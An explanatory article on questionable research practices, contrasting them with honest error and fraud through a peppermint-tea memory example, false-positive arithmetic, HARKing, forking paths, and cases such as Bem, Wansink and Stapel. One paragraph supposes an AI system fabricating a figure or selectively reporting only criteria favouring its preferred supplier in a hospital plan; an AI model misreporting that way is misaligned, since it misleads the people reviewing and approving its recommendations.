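# Questionable research practices as a middle ground between honest error and fraud

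## What separates a questionable research practice from error and from fraud?

A questionable research practice (QRP) is a way of producing, analysing or reporting data that is likely to mislead but is neither fraud nor a random mistake. A researcher who measures five outcomes and publishes only the one that worked has engaged in a QRP. So has one who drops inconvenient participants after seeing the results, or who presents a hunch formed from the data as a prediction made beforehand. Many QRPs make statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The term dates from 1992, and most writing about QRPs comes from psychology and medicine. They became a pressing subject in psychology after 2011, when other teams tried to repeat some well-known findings and could not.

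### A small experiment

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether peppermint tea helps people remember words. She recruits 40 students and picks 20 at random to drink tea. The other 20 drink warm water. Everyone hears a list of 30 words, and an hour later she counts how many each student can recall. The tea drinkers average 17 words and the water drinkers 14. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 words.

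The gap of three words may come from the tea, or from the draw, if students with better memories happened to be put in the tea group. The null hypothesis is the assumption that tea makes no difference, so that every student would have scored the same with either drink. The labels "tea" and "water" would then be arbitrary, and the psychologist can work out how often chance alone gives a gap like hers. She shuffles the labels among the 40 scores several thousand times and computes the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of three words or more, in either direction. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Here it is about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

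A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the tea is useless, and it does not factor in how plausible it was beforehand that a tea could improve memory. So a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2 percent chance that the tea is useless, though people often read it that way.

A false positive is a significant result where no real effect exists. If a researcher tests many drinks that have no effect, planning one test for each, about one test in 20 will give a false positive. The significance threshold sets this rate, but the rate holds only if she runs just the one test per drink and would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Choosing among several tests after seeing the results raises the rate.

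Effect size is separate from statistical significance. The tea effect is three words, or 0.75 standard deviations. With 4,000 students instead of 40, a gap of a third of a word would also have been significant, but too small to justify buying tea.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. If tea truly adds two words, an experiment with 20 students in each group will reach significance roughly one time in three, because only a gap of about 2.6 words or more gives a p-value below 0.05. The psychologist would need 64 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance, which is the customary target. If the smaller experiment does reach significance, it will overestimate the effect, because any gap above 2.6 words is larger than the true two.

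Replication means testing the claim again with new data, for instance with 40 other students. Even if tea really adds two words, a second experiment of the same size will miss the effect two times out of three. One failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the first result was false, and even weaker evidence that anyone did something wrong.

### How the definition took shape

The term "questionable research practices" (QRPs) comes from a 22-member panel convened by the US National Academies of science, engineering and medicine after a decade of publicised fraud cases. The panel's report, *Responsible Science* (1992), divided bad conduct into misconduct in science, QRPs, and "other misconduct", such as harassment or misuse of funds, which can happen in any workplace. It defined QRPs as actions that violate the traditional values of research and may harm the research process, and acknowledged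 that scientists disagreed about how serious they were. Most of its examples concern record-keeping and the treatment of colleagues, such as discarding data too soon, keeping poor records, giving authorship for minor services, refusing to share materials, and exploiting junior staff. Only one, using inappropriate statistical methods to enhance the significance of findings, is close to what people now usually mean by the term.

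The panel drew the line partly to protect scientists whose methods were merely unorthodox. Federal rules of the time counted "other serious deviations from accepted research practices" as misconduct, and the panel feared that someone could use so vague a phrase against such scientists. It wanted misconduct to mean fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It preferred to handle QRPs through peer review, appointments and teaching rather than formal proceedings, though it left institutions free to penalize some practices.

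Twenty years later, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed American psychologists about ten practices, and their 2012 article shaped how the term is now used. It described questionable research practices as exploiting "the gray area of acceptable practice" and said they can spuriously raise the chance of finding support for a hypothesis. *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) traces this phrasing through the later literature. The emphasis had moved from how researchers look after data to how they inflate evidence. The survey also blurred the boundary with fraud, because one of its ten practices was falsifying data.

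Nagy and colleagues compared eight definitions of questionable research practices and found that only the one from 1992 explicitly excluded misconduct. To write a better definition, they gathered 37 researchers at a psychology conference in 2022, 19 of whom stayed with the project to the end. They define a questionable research practice as a way of producing, maintaining, sharing, analysing or interpreting data that will probably lead to misleading conclusions, "typically in the interest of the researcher". The definition excludes practices that the researcher's field prohibits, such as fraud, and random errors, such as accidentally losing data. They therefore removed data falsification from their list of questionable practices.

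Their inventory has 40 practices: five in planning, four in data collection, seven in data processing, five in analysis, 14 in writing up and five in publication. Some are well known, such as HARKing, which is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first, and optional stopping, which is checking the results as data come in and ending the study at a convenient moment. Others are obscure, such as trying several seeds for a random-number generator and keeping the most favourable. P-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance, covers 13 separate practices. Questionable practices can also support a negative finding. For example, a company that wants to show that a drug has no side effects can test it at a dose too low to cause any.

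The group also judged how easily a reader with doctoral training could spot each practice in a published article. They rated 18 as detectable and 19 as detectable only with extra effort or material, such as the raw data or an analysis plan recorded beforehand. They thought three were undetectable, including leaving entire studies unpublished.

The list is the considered opinion of its contributors, nearly all of whom trained in psychology and most of whom were early in their careers. They did not follow the stricter procedures that exist for polling experts anonymously. They say the list is probably incomplete and that nobody knows how common or harmful most of its 40 practices are. Fields also differ over what belongs on such a list. Nagy and colleagues describe focus groups in which 105 researchers from five broad disciplines named 40 questionable practices (the matching number is a coincidence),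 and only one of these came up in all five disciplines.

Analytic flexibility, the set of defensible choices open to an analyst, is not itself on the list. The tea psychologist may measure memory in four ways, and Nagy and colleagues would object only if she left any of them out of her report.

### What US law counts as misconduct

Research misconduct is the technical name for scientific fraud. The current American definition comes from the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which revised the rules for biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing or reviewing research or in reporting its results, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. An executive order published in May (Federal Register,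 2025) defines scientific misconduct in nearly the same words.

Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Title 42*, as of August 2026, a finding of misconduct requires that the act depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, that the person committed it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the evidence make the allegation more likely true than not. The 2024 revision defined the three mental states for the first time. As the National Law Review summarises them, a person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

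The federal policy of 2000, which the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) reproduces, defined falsification to include omitting data or results, as well as changing them, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Read literally, that covers a good deal of selective reporting, the practice of publishing some outcomes or studies and leaving out others because of their results. But a finding of misconduct also requires a departure from accepted practice, and in many cases this requirement excludes selective reporting. If everyone in a field drops failed outcomes without saying so, then dropping them is not a departure, so the practice becomes less likely to count as misconduct as it spreads.

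### Intent, disclosure and direction

The tea experiment could go wrong in any of the three ways.

| | Honest error | Questionable practice | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An assistant types 12 for 21 | The psychologist also tested memory for faces, numbers and stories, found nothing, and reports only the words | She invents the last 15 students |
| Intent | None | Anything from habit to calculation | Intentional, knowing or reckless |
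| Disclosure | She cannot disclose a slip that she has not noticed | Every published number is true, and the others are missing | The scheme depends on concealment |
| Direction | Either way | Usually towards the result she hoped for | Usually towards the result she hoped for |

Outsiders can rarely see a researcher's intent, but they can often see whether the errors favor the hypothesis, and investigators use this as evidence. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, suggests in its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) that a committee reviewing many allegations could check whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis. If a paper contains ten independent errors, each as likely to hurt the hypothesis as to help it, at least nine will help it only about one time in a hundred.

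The direction of mistakes cannot separate a QRP from fraud, and it is an imperfect guide even to honesty. People recheck a disappointing number and leave a pleasing one alone, so a careful person's remaining mistakes may favor one result without any intent. Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts recalculated the statistics in 281 psychology articles for a 2011 study. About 15 percent of the articles contained at least one error that changed whether a result was statistically significant, and these errors often favored the result the researchers expected. The word "random" in the 2025 definition therefore matters, because mistakes that tend to favor one result are not random, and if they come from uneven checking, they begin to look like a QRP.

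People who approve or reject plans written by AI systems face a similar three-way distinction. An AI system might recommend that a hospital move its records to a new supplier. A figure in the plan may be an accidental mistake, or the system may have made it up. Or every figure may be correct, but the system compared a dozen suppliers on 20 criteria and reported only the criteria on which its favourite wins. Intent is even harder to establish for an AI system than for a scientist, so a reviewer has to rely on whether the plan discloses all the comparisons and whether its errors and omissions favour the recommendation.

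### Three cases from psychology and nutrition

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. More than 1,000 people took part, and eight of the nine experiments gave significant results. In the first, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. They were right 53.1 percent of the time for erotic pictures, where chance predicts 50 percent, and did no better than chance for other kinds of picture. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in the same issue that Bem had mixed exploration with confirmation, and that with several types of picture and several possible comparisons, something was likely to stand out by chance. Other teams then repeated his experiments on memory, with more than 3,000 participants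 in one set of studies, and found no effect.

Bem's critics faulted how he arrived at the tests he ran, but they did not claim that he had made up data. He may well have thought every one of those tests reasonable. He had also disclosed a good deal, including a change in the mix of pictures partway through the first experiment, and he has continued to defend the findings.

In a 2016 blog post, Brian Wansink, who ran Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, praised a visiting student's diligence in reanalysing data from a failed study of an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet. He had told her there must be something in the data to salvage, and she kept testing new hypotheses until there were several papers. Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown found about 150 numerical inconsistencies in four of the papers. These were a different kind of fault from p-hacking, and they drew scrutiny to the rest of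 his work. In 2018 a Cornell investigation found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreported data, problematic statistical techniques, poor record-keeping and inappropriate authorship. Journals of the American Medical Association retracted six of his articles at once. Wansink admitted mistakes but denied fraud.

So a university can treat a practice as misconduct even if the federal definition, on most readings, does not cover it. The National Academies committee cites a survey of 189 American universities in which more than half had misconduct policies broader than the federal standard, and more than 45 percent still used the "other serious deviations" clause that the 1992 panel had tried to get rid of.

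The third case is clearly fraud. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, would design a study with a colleague, claim to run it at schools through his own contacts, and come back with data he had made up. Three junior researchers reported him in 2011, and the investigating committees found fraud in 55 of his publications. Bem and Wansink had data from real students and diners, which another analyst could in principle have used to reach other conclusions, whereas many of Stapel's participants did not exist.

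### Where the line is in dispute

Researchers disagree about nearly every part of this scheme, including the role of intent. John and her co-authors wrote of exploiting a grey area, which sounds deliberate. Nagy and colleagues mentioned intent in their first definition but removed it during revision, arguing that people also fall into QRPs through ignorance or social pressure. Flores-Kanter (2026), in *Commentary on Nagy et al. (2025)*, objects that without intent there is no principled way to tell a questionable act from a fraudulent one. He proposes classifying acts by three ethical principles: honesty, openness and prudence. Under his proposal, deliberate deception violates honesty and is misconduct, while being merely careless or uncommunicative falls short of the other two principles and is a QRP, so an honest mistake can also be a QRP.

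Part of the disagreement comes from using the classification for different purposes. A disciplinary committee needs to know what the researcher intended, but intent does not matter to a reader who wants to know whether tea helps memory, because three unreported tests distort the p-value by the same amount whether the psychologist hid them or forgot them. The kind of intent also matters. A researcher who removes three sleepy participants intends to remove them, but may not intend to mislead anyone.

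It is harder to settle whether a practice can be questionable when researchers disclose it. Daniël Wigboldus and Ron Dotsch argued in 2016 that only the reporting of a data analysis can be questionable, not the analysis itself. Flores-Kanter takes a similar view of p-hacking, calling it questionable only when researchers conceal it. Nagy and colleagues disagree, writing that lack of transparency is often, but not always, the defining feature of a QRP. Their own inventory supports this, since several of the 18 practices that they rate as detectable are done openly, such as using a statistical model whose assumptions the data violate, or citing unreliable research. Researchers can report a uselessly low dose in the methods section of a drug trial and still mislead most of the people who read that the drug is safe.

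For practices of selection, however, Wigboldus and Dotsch are mostly right. If the tea psychologist writes that she ran four memory tests and that one came out at 0.02, a competent reader can discount the result, and she has done nothing wrong. But disclosure works only if readers do discount the result, and an honest author can disclose only the analyses she remembers running, not those she would have run had the data looked different.

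Daniël Lakens, a Dutch methodologist, counts questionable research practices (QRPs) as misconduct. The Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity requires that non-scientific interests and preferences not determine a researcher's choice of methods and analysis. Someone who picks an analysis because it gives a publishable answer breaks that rule, so Lakens does not see this as a grey area. Kolstoe (2023), in *Defining the spectrum of Questionable Research Practices (QRPs)*, also wants to give up the separate category, because it implies that QRPs are less serious. He prefers a single spectrum from honest mistakes to crime, and warns that people can slide along it when they try to cover up small infringements. Stapel's memoir fits that picture. He describes habits that he took to be common in his field, and then the first time he changed a few numbers in a data file.

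However, critics have long worried about vague offences, and they usually cite Denmark. Its committees on scientific dishonesty used a broad definition, and in 2003 they ruled against Bjørn Lomborg over his book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. The science ministry overturned the ruling, partly because the definition was too broad, and Denmark later narrowed it. In the United States, the National Academies committee reviewed the years when federal rules still contained the "other serious deviations" clause and found no evidence that it had discouraged innovative research. It found one controversial application, to a researcher accused of sexual offences on field trips. The committee still kept the narrow federal definition, because an agency can lose its credibility over a single mishandled case.

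That committee renamed QRPs "detrimental research practices". The 1992 panel had written that QRPs do not directly damage the integrity of the research process. By 2017 its successors had concluded that some were "not questionable at all", because they clearly violated the basic tenets of research, and that together QRPs might do more harm than misconduct. Tamás Nagy agrees about the harm, and calls QRPs "a death by a thousand cuts for scientific credibility" in the Association for Psychological Science's *International Team Constructs Definition, Inventory of Questionable Research Practices*. But he and his co-authors keep the older word. They argue that fabricating data is plainly wrong and therefore never questionable, so "questionable" marks the cases that need judgement. The new name has not caught on, and Kolstoe and Flores-Kanter, who agree with Nagy about little else, also write of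 questionable practices.

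## How can choosing among analyses produce false findings that nobody planned?

The tea psychologist who ran four memory tests and reported only the one that worked published no false numbers, but her choice can still mislead people. To see how much, we can assume that peppermint tea does nothing for memory and calculate how often she would announce that it helps.

### The arithmetic of several tests

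At the usual threshold of 0.05, one planned test of a useless tea gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. Suppose she runs two tests that are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Both come out non-significant 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time, so she gets at least one false positive 9.75 percent of the time. Each further test multiplies the chance of avoiding a false positive by another 0.95. For k independent tests at a threshold of α:

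chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^k

That comes to about 19 percent for four tests, 23 percent for five, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for 20. It passes 50 percent at 14 tests. Similar arithmetic applies to the p-value she published, 0.02, which was the smallest of four. If the tests are independent and the tea is useless, the smallest of four p-values will be 0.02 or below about 8 percent of the time.

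Her tests are not independent, because the same 40 students took all four. If the draw happened to put the students with the best memories in the tea group, that group will probably do better on faces and stories as well as on words. This correlation makes her less likely to get at least one false positive, but it does not reduce the average number of false positives. If 1,000 useless drinks were each given 20 memory tests, about 1,000 of the 20,000 tests would give a false positive, however strongly the tests were correlated. If the tests were independent, those false positives would be spread over about 640 drinks. If the 20 tests were exact copies of one another, the false positives would all fall on about 50 drinks, 20 to each. Real sets of outcomes lie between these extremes.

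Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking on data with no real effect. When a simulated researcher could pick among ten uncorrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate was roughly 40 percent, as expected from ten independent tests, and it fell as the outcomes became more alike. Larger samples gave no protection. A single test has a 5 percent false-positive rate whether each group has 30 people or 300, so each extra test adds about the same risk at either size.

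A simple correction for this, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would need a p-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive would go back to about 5 percent. But the analyst has to know how many tests to divide by, and this is often unclear even to her.

### Four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure how often a few common liberties in data analysis produce false findings. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples, drawing every observation from the same distribution so that any significant result was false. The basic experiment had two groups of 20. They let the simulated researcher make some choices after seeing the data and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

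| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one planned test) | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender, or to report an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and extra participants | 14.4% |
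| Outcomes, extra participants and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The four choices produce many more false positives together because their options multiply. A researcher who combines three versions of the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to compare the conditions has 72 possible analyses. If these were independent, she would almost always get at least one false positive. Because they overlap heavily, the false-positive rate is 61 percent, about what 18 independent tests would give. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, she would still get a false positive in 21.5 percent of samples.

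The gender row shows an increase even though the simulation assigned gender by coin flip, so it had no connection to anything. Much of the increase comes from the option of reporting that the treatment works differently for men and women, which is close to being a separate test with its own chance of a false positive.

Optional stopping, or adding participants after a look at the data, can produce false findings because the researcher keeps going only when the result disappoints her. Many researchers think it harmless because more data should bring them closer to the truth. But the p-value drifts up and down as participants come in, and in some experiments on useless treatments it dips below 0.05 for a while before rising again. A researcher who stops during the dip reports a significant effect. In the simulation, one who started with 10 people per group and tested again after every new pair,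 up to 50 per group, found a significant effect 22 percent of the time. Starting with 20 per group lowered the rate to 16 percent, and testing only after every 20 additional people per group lowered it to about 10 percent. A researcher who could keep adding participants and testing indefinitely would eventually get a significant result from any useless treatment. Stopping early is legitimate if she decides beforehand when she will look and lowers the threshold to allow for it, as statisticians have proposed for medical trials.

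Simmons and his co-authors also ran a real experiment to produce evidence for an impossible claim. They played students either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. The short version of the report described 20 students and two songs. The full version described 34 students, a third song that the researchers had dropped, and about a dozen questions, including one on the square root of 100. The researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

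These figures show what can happen when a researcher uses every liberty, but they don't measure how often researchers do. They also concern single studies. Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024) point out in *Accumulating evidence across studies* that many articles report several studies with the same methods throughout, which leaves less room for choice. If a researcher has a 61 percent chance of a false positive in her first study, but then has to repeat exactly that analysis on new data, the chance of two false positives in a row is 3 percent. If she can choose her analysis afresh in the second study, it is 37 percent. Simmons and his co-authors had already warned that a follow-up testing the same idea with a different measure and different controls gives little protection. Whether a multi-study article is reassuring therefore depends on how closely its methods match, and on whether the laboratory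 ran other studies that it left out.

### Hypotheses that arrive after the results

P-hacking means changing the analysis until it supports the hypothesis, whereas HARKing means changing the hypothesis to fit the result. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing in 1998, from "hypothesizing after the results are known".

Suppose the tea psychologist had also asked her students about mood, appetite, headaches and so on, 20 questions in all, and the tea drinkers reported better sleep. She then reads up on mint and sleep, finds a plausible mechanism, and writes an introduction predicting that peppermint tea improves sleep. She has run one standard test on sleep and reported it correctly. But with 20 independent questions, there was a 64 percent chance that at least one would show a difference by chance alone, and she would have written the introduction to match whichever one did.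 The reader sees one prediction that came true and doesn't learn about the other 19 questions.

Getting an idea from data is fine. The psychologist could say that she noticed a difference in sleep and would like to test it on new students. HARKing misleads because she uses the same data to form the hypothesis and to confirm it, and those data were bound to agree with a hypothesis built to fit them.

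The line between HARKing and p-hacking is not always clear. Stefan and Schönbrodt give the example of a researcher who finds an effect only in one subgroup. It looks like p-hacking if she presents the result as support for her general theory, and like HARKing if she claims to have predicted the effect only in that subgroup. The false-positive rate is the same either way.

### One analysis, many possible paths

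In all these cases the researcher runs several tests and could in principle list them. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem also affects researchers who run only one test. Their argument depends on what a p-value means.

When the tea psychologist shuffled her labels, each shuffle stood for an experiment that could have happened if tea were useless. She applied the same comparison to every shuffle, which assumes that she would have made that comparison whatever the data looked like. If she chose it after looking at the data, the assumption is false. Some of the shuffled data sets would have led her to a different comparison, and some of those comparisons would have been significant too. A useless tea therefore gives a significant result more than 5 percent of the time, even though she calculates only one p-value.

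Suppose she is sincere throughout. She tests 20 students in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, giving tea to half of each group. Before doing any statistics, she plots the scores, as any careful analyst would. The tea drinkers did better than the others in the afternoon, but there was little difference in the morning. This makes sense to her, because a stimulating drink should help most when people are tired after lunch. She decides the afternoon students are the right group for testing her theory, runs one statistical test on their scores, and gets a p-value of 0.03.

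If the gap had appeared in the morning instead, she would have reasoned that afternoon students have already had several cups of coffee, which would mask any effect of tea, and she would have run one test on the morning students. Either way, she would have felt that the theory dictated the analysis. But if the tea has no effect, each session has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant gap, and she always tests the session where the gap looks bigger. Her false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, the same as if she had run both tests and hidden the worse one, because looking at the graph led her to the same selection.

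A researcher who chose her test based on the data can honestly say that she ran only one. Gelman and Loken think this explains why arguments about p-hacking make no progress. They distinguish an analyst who fixes the test in advance, one who chooses a single test based on the data, and one who runs many tests and reports the best. Critics usually mean to accuse researchers of choosing the test based on the data. Researchers hear an accusation of running many tests, truthfully deny it, and conclude that their p-values are as valid as if they had fixed the test in advance.

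Gelman and Loken's best evidence for alternative paths of analysis is a pair of studies published in the same psychology journal in the same year. One, by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, found that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The other, by Kristina Durante and colleagues, found that ovulation pushed single women towards Barack Obama and married women towards Mitt Romney. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, while Durante's team compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Beall and Tracy reported an effect for women in general, while Durante's team reported effects for single and married women separately. Each choice is defensible, and both teams got significant results. A difference for pink alone, or for red alone, would also have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory.

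A well-formed hypothesis does not solve this, because one scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to many statistical ones. Bem and two co-authors defended his precognition experiment by saying that they had settled on erotic pictures beforehand, based on earlier studies. Gelman and Loken did not doubt this, but the theory could also have explained students doing significantly worse than chance on those pictures, since arousal could have interfered with their precognition.

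Gelman and Loken defend criticising researchers for analyses they never ran. A p-value is a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning. Researchers could insist that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken accept that this is possible, but ask why the researchers did not then record the plan beforehand. They have more sympathy for a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different paper, and says that a paper should report what its authors found. But she then has to give up the claim that her result would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

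The argument is limited because it shows that a reported p-value is too small but not by how much, since nobody can observe what an analyst would have done with other data. In the tea example the false-positive rate doubled, and it would be higher for an analyst with more splits and outcomes to choose from. Gelman and Loken do not claim that the findings they criticise are false, only that the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The practical importance of the argument therefore depends on how much reasonable analyses of the same data differ, which other researchers have since measured directly.

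### Why significant effects look too big

Choosing results by their significance also exaggerates real effects. In the earlier example, tea truly adds two words, but an experiment with 20 students per group reaches significance only if the gap is about 2.6 words or more. If the researcher publishes only significant results, the published gap averages about 3.4 words, 70 percent more than the true effect.

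With 64 students per group, a gap of only 1.4 words is enough to reach significance. Many experiments that underestimate the effect now do too, and the average significant gap is about 2.2 words. The exaggeration shrinks because the threshold excludes fewer results.

The exaggeration grows quickly when power is low. If tea helps people remember just half a word more, an experiment with 20 people per group has about a 7 percent chance of a significant result, not much higher than if tea did nothing. The significant differences in the right direction still average about three words, six times the real effect. About one significant result in seven points the wrong way, suggesting that tea harms memory. A significant result here gives almost no information about the size of the effect, and a large reported effect is a reason to be more suspicious of a small study.

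*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering articles published between 1960 and 2011. Average power was 24 percent for small effects, the kind these fields most often study. At that level, statistically significant estimates are on average about twice the true size. The voting study by Durante and her colleagues looks like an example of this exaggeration, since it implied a swing of around 20 percentage points in women's voting intentions over the menstrual cycle. Gelman and Loken note that, according to the polls, very few people change their minds during a presidential campaign.

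Exaggerated effects also lead researchers to make later studies too small. A researcher who believes the published figure of 3.4 words will calculate that 23 students per group give her an 80 percent chance of confirming it. Since tea actually adds two words, her chance is a little under 40 percent. If she fails, she may conclude that the original finding was false when it was only exaggerated.

P-hacking makes the exaggeration worse. An analyst who tries several outcomes or exclusion rules gets several estimates of the same effect and keeps one that passed the significance threshold, usually one of the largest. She may have good reasons for her choice. Gelman and Loken quote the political scientist Macartan Humphreys and colleagues, who observe that a researcher with several reasonable measures may correctly infer that the one giving a significant result is probably the least noisy, and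 then wrongly base her conclusions on that measure alone.

### From one experiment to a whole field

The share of published findings that are false depends partly on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true, so a 5 percent false-positive rate does not mean that 5 percent of published findings are false. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a short formula for this share.

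If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, studies with 80 percent power detect 80 of them. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also come out significant, so 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36 percent, are false. If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 30 percent, about what Simmons and his co-authors found with three of their four choices combined, there are 270 false positives alongside the 80 true ones, and 77 percent of the significant results are false.

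| True hypotheses out of 1,000 | Power | Error rate | True positives | False positives | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 | 80% | 30% | 80 | 270 | 77% |
| 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 80% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 500 | 80% | 30% | 400 | 150 | 27% |

Testing unlikely hypotheses with small studies can produce a literature in which most findings are false, even without any questionable practice, as the third row shows. When half the hypotheses are true, most findings are true even with a great deal of flexibility in analysis.

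Ioannidis's formula also covers several teams working on the same question. If five teams each run one honest test of every hypothesis, each false hypothesis has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of giving at least one team a significant result, so about 204 of the 900 false hypotheses will do so. Practically all of the 100 true ones will too. If journals publish only the significant results, a practice known as publication bias, two thirds of the claims are false even though no team chose among its own analyses.

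The 270-to-80 comparison slightly overstates the harm of flexibility, because flexibility also helps researchers find true effects. In Ioannidis's model, enough bias to push the error rate to 30 percent would also raise the true positives from 80 to about 85. This gain is small because power was already high, but at low power it can matter a good deal. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, give the example of p-hacking that raises the error rate from 5 to 10 percent and power from 20 to 40 percent. With 100 true hypotheses in 1,000, that doubles both the false positives, from 45 to 90, and the true positives, from 20 to 40, so the share of positive findings that are false stays at 69 percent. Whether p-hacking makes a literature less reliable therefore depends partly on how low its power was to begin with.

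The title of Ioannidis's article claims more than his formula can prove. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found "a degree of circularity" in the proof. They argued that his model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide, so most study types were bound to come out less than 50 percent likely to be true. In *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that their methods were practically identical to his, that his equations accept any p-value, and that his examples ranged from 0.1 percent to 85 percent likely to be true.

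The most important input is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows for any field. In the table, raising it from one in ten to one in two lowers the share of false findings from 36 percent to 6 percent. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) explains that the framework also sorts hypotheses into true and false, and that critics consider its assumptions pessimistic. A tea that adds a twentieth of a word is hard to place in either category. So the calculation is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the share of false findings, but it cannot establish that most findings are false.

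### How poor methods can spread

Researchers keep using methods that mislead them, although statisticians have complained about low power since 1962. They may be responding to incentives, since small studies are cheap and journals favor positive results. Smaldino and McElreath's explanation does not require researchers to respond to incentives. Methods differ between laboratories, and some produce more papers. Laboratories with more papers place more students in jobs, and those students take their supervisors' methods with them. Methods that produce more papers therefore become more common, even if everyone is honest and believes their own methods are sound.

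They tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. In the main version, every laboratory has 80 percent power and one in ten of the new hypotheses it tests is true, as in the first row of the table above. Laboratories differ in effort, a number between 1 and 100 for how rigorously they work. More effort gives fewer false positives but slows the laboratory down. Laboratories publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. In each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its effort with an occasional small random change. The program repeats this a million times.

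The model's two equations show what selection acts on. With effort e, a laboratory starts a study in any given round with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Its false-positive rate is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e). Leaving replications aside, that gives the following:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 62.5% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
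| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A careless laboratory gains a little from working faster and much more from getting more positive results. Over the simulated generations, effort fell to its minimum and false findings came to dominate the literature.

Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline with replication. They made every replication publishable for half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory lost 100 times the credit of a paper whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the bottom, though more slowly. A simpler version with only careful and careless laboratories showed why. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but the most successful laboratories were careless ones that had escaped checking by luck. Because the most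 successful laboratories have the most descendants, careless methods still spread.

The simulation had a bug. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from the published description, and the programmer did not look at the original code until the new version was finished. Most results matched, but one differed because the original program ignored changes in how often each laboratory chose to replicate. With the bug fixed, laboratories at first turned almost entirely to replication, because it was a reliable way to publish, and later abandoned it once low effort made new positive findings easy to get. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath issued a *Correction* (2023) and kept their conclusions. Separately, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to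 improve research quality*, reproduced the decline in effort before using the model to test random audits.

Getting the same result from new code shows that it follows from the assumptions, but most of the disagreement is about the assumptions themselves. In the model, publication counts decide careers, negative results on new hypotheses are worthless, and no one reads the papers to judge their quality. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real hiring committees often look at quality, and that there is still plenty of good science. They say that this may be enough to counteract the pressure in some fields.

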